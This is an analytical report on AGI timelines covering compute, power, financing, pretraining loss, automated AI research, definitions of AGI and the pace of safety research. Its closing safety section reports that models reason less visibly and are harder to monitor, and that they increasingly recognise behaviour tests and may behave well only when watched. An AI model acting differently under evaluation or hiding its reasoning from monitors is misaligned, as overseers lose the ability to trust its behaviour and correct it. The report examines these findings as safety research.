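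Seven years is a large effect, and it depends on assumptions close to those in the last row of the invented example. The study also assumes that AI could not speed up its own development without more compute. This assumption looked safer in 2025 than it does now. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

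Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this estimate was the main reason the AI Futures Project changed its forecast. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, the most bullish of them put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI as defined here, will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down.

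The forecast moved by about a year in three months, but not because anyone's budget changed. A forecast for 2027 cannot depend much on future spending, because companies have already ordered most of the chips they will use by then. Spending matters more for later dates. The AI Futures Project assumes that growth in compute and in the number of human researchers will slow over time, so if AGI doesn't come soon, its model spreads the remaining probability over many more years.

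METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) assumes that compute growth and algorithmic progress will continue at about their current rates. Its predicted date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how quickly automation follows from effective compute. The other inputs have only modest effects. METR names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of its two main uncertainties.

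### Power stations and chip factories

Even a company with unlimited money would have to wait for electricity. The International Energy Agency expects the power demand of AI data centres to double by 2030, adding about as much as Great Britain uses (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). The agency counted 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts, which would cost about $1.6 trillion at New Carlisle's price. It found that power generation and grids were barely keeping up. Chips can't be used in a building without a grid connection, so at many sites a late connection would now delay the whole project.

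Money does shorten some of these waits. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in Memphis about four months after starting work, partly by bringing in portable gas turbines instead of waiting for grid power. By February 2025 it had doubled the site's computing power. This method is expensive, and it works less well when many companies try it, because turbine makers also have long backlogs. According to Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, researchers in the data centre industry find that construction and investment are still speeding up, but that builders are running short of power and skilled workers and meeting more local opposition.

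Chip factories take longer still, usually several years to build and equip. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A customer that offers TSMC twice the price can get its chips sooner, but the world gets hardly any more chips that year. Higher prices mainly increase supply several years later, and only if manufacturers believe the demand will last.

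Better use of existing chips eases the shortage somewhat. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* examines chips, power, data and investment, and judges that current growth could feasibly continue to 2030 in all of them. It lists a change in investors' mood as one of the most likely reasons growth might not continue.

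### If investors stop paying

The biggest technology companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of five of them was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They have been borrowing the difference. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that they will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. That is around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

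The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. If the AI company then fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer. The Bank warns that such links make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. It also credits AI investment with supporting global growth, and it doesn't predict a crash.

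Shareholders have already shown some doubts. In July Alphabet raised its spending plans, and its shares fell more than 7% in a day, their worst fall in over a year, Fortune (2026) reported. Four of the five companies that had reported results by then still kept or raised their budgets, and Alphabet said it would spend significantly more in 2027. Many of the companies could not cut spending quickly even if they wanted to. Meta alone has agreed to pay $279 billion for future data centre leases, up from $183 billion three months earlier.

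The main argument that AI spending will continue is the demand for AI. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that the use of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them. Companies that can sell all their compute will be able to borrow more easily than a fusion company, because they earn revenue long before they reach their goal. But it isn't yet clear that customers will pay enough to cover the cost of the data centres.

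A fall in investment would slow progress rather than end it. Existing chips would work for years, and researchers could keep improving the methods. But slower progress can lead to less funding, which slows progress further, as happened in US fusion research. This could happen in AI because companies depend on lenders who use each new model to judge whether the next one will be worth its price.

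## Whether AGI still waits on a missing discovery

Most of the money going into AI pays for more of what already works. That is a good plan if AGI resembles the human genome in 1990, when reading the rest mainly required faster and cheaper machines, but a poor one if it resembles an HIV vaccine in 1997, when researchers did not know how to make anyone immune. AI experts disagree about which comparison fits.

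Those who think a discovery is missing usually reason like this:

1. AGI has to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, including jobs that take a newcomer months to learn.
2. People learn such jobs from little practice, helped by a general understanding of how the world works.
3. Today's models cannot learn that way, and training bigger ones on more data will not change this.
4. AGI therefore depends on a discovery, and nobody knows when it will come.

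Almost all of the dispute is about how much more training can do.

### What the doubters think is missing

Yann LeCun, whose 1989 digit-reading network was a forerunner of AlexNet, thinks AI lacks a world model, an internal simulation that lets a machine predict an action's results before taking it. He proposed a design for one in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world for a machine to learn such a model from it. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes by eye, about as much as the largest language models get from most of the public text on the internet.

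Some of LeCun's predictions have failed. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. The next year, GPT-4 answered such questions easily.

He also argued that language models were bound to fail at long tasks because their errors accumulate. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each step, its chance of completing n steps without an error is (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1%, it would complete 100 steps only 37% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that models never notice and repair their mistakes and that e stays the same. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the chance to 90%. In *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk, Dubois says progress has felt sudden partly because the tools became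 reliable enough to be useful. Time horizons on METR's software tasks used to double every seven months. For recent models they have doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year, according to *METR Time Horizons* (2026).

In March 2025, LeCun said on the Big Technology podcast that there was no way scaling up language models would produce human-level AI within two years, a period that ends in a few months. He has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models. There is some evidence that his approach works on a small scale. V-JEPA 2, a model his group at Meta trained on more than a million hours of video and then 62 hours of robot recordings, could control a robot to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

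Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, is more cautious. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an "age of scaling", and that the field was now returning to an "age of research", but with much bigger computers. He thinks models generalise far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but will probably have a less successful career than a student who did well after 100 hours. He expected a system that learns as people do to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

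A few days later Sutskever added that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. The results of 2026 therefore don't refute him, and it is hard to think of any result short of AGI that would.

Many researchers shared these doubts. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Reasoning models were only six months old at the time, and most of the 475 respondents worked at universities, not at the companies training the largest models. The question also didn't define "current approaches". Reasoning models use the same kind of network as before but learn partly by trial and error, so a respondent could reasonably consider them either a new approach or an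 extension of current ones.

Patel himself makes the most practical objection, that models do not learn on the job. In a June 2025 essay he compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing the next student written notes on what went wrong. The numbers that training sets inside a model normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can keep notes but does not build up skill over months as an employee does. Patel guessed that by 2032 AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does. His objection has held up better than LeCun's examples of what a text model could never know, because it concerns something developers have not yet built.

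### The 2026 record

People who think current methods are enough argue from experience:

1. Models keep getting better at predicting text as companies add compute and improve their methods, and they become more capable as they do.
2. Abilities that critics called missing, such as reasoning in many steps, have appeared after more training of much the same networks.
3. The remaining gaps are of the same kind, so they will close too.

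Their best evidence comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but he says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog). The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean users confirmed that it was correct, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). Nobody had proved the conjecture in 167 years, so Claude cannot have copied a proof from its training text.

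Exam scores have also risen steeply. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions from many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model answered 8% of them correctly. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Fable's access to tools exaggerates the improvement somewhat but cannot account for most of it.

These results are much stronger evidence that current methods can produce new ideas than that they can replace an accountant. Mathematics is close to ideal for Nelson's kind of learning by experiment, since a computer can check a proof within minutes. Exam answers are easy to check too, because they are already known. Companies train reasoning models by rewarding them for correct answers, so progress should be fastest where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports this sort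 of unevenness. When reasoning models arrived, progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability, but not on the fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such conditions.

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of them correctly on a single try. But when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every slightly changed version of a question, the average fell to 86%. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with those than with text.

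The exam somewhat understates how reliable models are because it consists of questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Still, misreading one simple chart in ten would be too many errors for an accountant. The results also support a weaker version of LeCun's view. Models trained mostly on text can do original mathematics and still have trouble seeing what is in a picture.

Nobody knows whether fixing that trouble requires a discovery. The error rates are already low, and developers have reduced other error rates through ordinary work. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, a running list of its smaller studies, found that about half of the software fixes that passed a standard automated test would still not have satisfied the software's maintainers. Good test scores can therefore hide a lot of remaining work, but it looks like work that money can speed up. Learning on the job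 is the better candidate for a missing discovery, because progress on exams doesn't show that a model can do it.

### The pretraining acceleration

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published unusually direct evidence on whether the basic method of AI is reaching its limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, pretraining, in which a model is trained to predict a very large body of data. He released figures on how well OpenAI's models, before any later training, predict a fixed sample of the company's own code.

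The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Log-perplexity is the average of these values over a whole text. Huxiu gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%.

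Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast. Scaling laws would lead one to expect the decline to slow.

A change of this size could greatly affect arrival dates, because Pachocki links particular abilities to particular scores. According to Huxiu's summary, models became much better at mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8, and at about 0.76 they began to produce a series of original results on open mathematical problems. He thinks another jump may come between 0.70 and 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

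But the acceleration may be a one-off. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The pseudonymous commenter gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) thinks the company failed to train larger models for much of that time, then solved the problem in about March 2026 and could apply two years of accumulated research at once, on chips it already had. This fits both the flat stretch and the sudden drop in loss. If it is right, the fall should slow once the backlog runs out, so another year at the new rate would be strong evidence against it.

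The data are also thin, covering only 13 models from one company, and OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Broader measures of capability, including Epoch AI's index, show no matching break. According to the Swedish site Techkoll (2026), METR's researchers proposed on 5 December that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing a longer answer, which affects the broader measures but not the loss.

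Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss misses what a model later gains from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. That gain can be large. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. So when pretraining stalled at OpenAI, reinforcement learning kept improving its models. This gives some support to the view that current methods are enough, but reinforcement learning on this scale was fairly new, and nobody in 2022 had predicted when it would arrive.

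### Money that buys researchers

Sponsors of the historical programmes could buy machines quickly, but they could not add trained scientists as fast. Once an AI company's models can do research, it can add research capacity by buying more chips. It can run thousands of copies of a model and upgrade them all at once when a better one is ready. If AGI needs a missing discovery, spending might then produce it too.

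In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he said it might totally fail. In September 2026 the company reported that its AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). This figure measures how much work the agents did, not whether it led to discoveries. The agents also completed, without help, 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March.

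Anthropic reports that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated in the organisation's *Notes* in July that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes each researcher more than twice as productive. The gain is less than eightfold because writing code is only part of research, and the easiest code to add is often the least valuable.

Better models can speed up the research that produces the next ones, but whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how fast the research gets harder. Suppose a company's first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months, and each doubling lets it run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. The numbers in the table are invented. λ has the same meaning as before, so when λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much.

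| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | λ | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1 | 9 months | 4 months |
| 1.5 times | 0.5 | 13 months | 15 months |
| 2.5 times | 1 | 15 months | 29 months |

In the first case, progress keeps accelerating without extra money for chips, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. In the other two, it slows down, even though the company has 16 times as many researchers by the fifth doubling. Nobody has measured the real values well enough to say which case is closest to reality.

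Several things could hold automated researchers back. They need compute for experiments and run on the same chips those experiments use. Methods that only help in large training runs are hard to find with small ones, although Davidson thinks this is unlikely to slow the process much. People may also still have to do some of the work. If AI did 90% of the work in a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go ten times as fast, and better AI could not speed it up further.

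Some of the work suits automation well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. They caution that this comparison understates the importance of designs, many of which made large training runs possible. But improving data largely means trying one selection after another and seeing which model does best, and automated researchers could do much of that. Automation would help less if developers ran out of useful text and artificial data proved a poor substitute, which the study did not test.

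The evidence that AI has already sped up its own development is disputed. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, but Huxiu notes that AI assistance is not the only possible explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that reasoning models may explain the increase. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when agents were too weak to have helped much, and that increase is usually attributed to reasoning models. Anthropic's doubling came about a year later and may have been a delayed result of the same change, since neither company has sped up twice. This doesn't rule out a contribution from AI assistance, but it makes one doubling at one company weak evidence of a self-reinforcing process.

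In the invented example at the start of the report, a missing discovery had a 4% chance of turning up each year. If automated researchers did ten years of research every year, the chance of making the discovery within three years would be 71%, compared with 12% at the ordinary pace. This is why spending on AI could bring a discovery forward more than spending on cancer or fusion did.

However, it works only if the experiments can speed up too. Mathematicians can check a proof in minutes or days. Testing whether a model can learn a job over six months as well as a person may take close to six months, unless researchers find a quicker test that predicts the result. HIV vaccine researchers faced the same difficulty and had no such test. So the ability most likely to need a discovery may also be one of the slowest to test.

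### Which definition of AGI

No test for AGI is generally accepted, so a company could meet or miss the same target year depending on the definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it includes no way to measure this. The definition had financial consequences because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had been reached. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any announcement of AGI.

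*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching the abilities of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten kinds of ability, such as mathematics, vision and working memory, each worth 10%. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. At that rate, a model would score 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which is close to what Patel means by learning on the job. A model that still scored zero there could get at most 90% overall.

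Definitions based on work give much later dates. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. An occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, so the two questions are nearly the same, yet the change in wording moved the date by 69 years.

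Both of those dates are now outdated, since the answers came before reasoning models. But even forecasters who use current evidence can differ by decades because one counts physical jobs, such as plumbing, and another doesn't. The AI Futures Project, for example, gives roughly even odds that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, a forecast that leaves out physical jobs.

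A narrow definition of a goal can be harmless, as it was for the Human Genome Project, or leave out what people wanted, as ICOT's did. A model that passes every exam but cannot learn a new job would be more like ICOT's computers, at least for an investor counting on it to replace employees. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing is getting harder as models improve. A sponsor who wants to know in 2030 whether a goal has been met would benefit from writing down the test now.

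### The pace of safety research

Developers could reach AGI, by any of these definitions, before they know how to keep it under control. Safety researchers want to be able to tell what a model is trying to do and to correct it if that is harmful. One approach is interpretability, which examines the calculations inside a model to work out how it reaches its answers.

For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain these mechanisms completely. In December 2026 its leader wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that a full account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains. Both teams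 are among the best equipped in the field, and neither cited a shortage of money as the reason for dropping complete explanation as its main aim.

Progress in AI can also undo progress in safety. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to Lindsey, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Tests are also becoming less informative. In another of METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor compared 19 tests of whether models behave well with 36 tests of what they can do, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the situation looks fake. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may not do so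 elsewhere.

By Nelson's standard, money can speed up capability research more easily than safety research. A company can see within weeks whether a change to its training lowers the loss, but it has no comparable measure of whether a model is trustworthy. A bigger budget for existing tests would mostly buy more results that are hard to interpret.

Pachocki has proposed that each company commit not to train past a certain loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. AGI's arrival would then depend on progress in safety research, and more chips alone could not bring it forward. Kaplan supports shared limits but thinks loss alone is a poor basis for them. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, a loss limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the delay to find better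 training methods.

There is reason for more optimism about safety research, because researchers can give up on a complete explanation and still find useful ones. Lindsey's team has found it feasible to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though not as its main defence. The tools are improving quickly. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in *Circuits Updates* a better version of a tool that shows which concepts a model is using partway through its calculations. The improvement came mostly from discarding the noisiest data. The DeepMind team also wants to judge its work by whether it solves practical problems, which should give it the quick, clear results that the older goal lacked.

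Automated researchers could help with safety too. In *Import AI 478*, Clark (2026) describes how Resolution, a safety start-up, had AI agents translate a difficult theorem in geometry into a form that a computer can check. One researcher worked with agents on a 112-page plan, which other agents carried out in about a week, producing about 600,000 lines of Lean for an estimated $135,000. The company hopes to use the result to study why trained models behave as they do in new situations, and has already used it to extend part of the relevant theory. Clark co-founded Anthropic and has an interest in such methods succeeding, and the theorem was decades old. But the project shows that money can now quickly buy some of the mathematics behind safety research. Money will help less in the parts of the field where nobody yet knows what a correct answer would look like.
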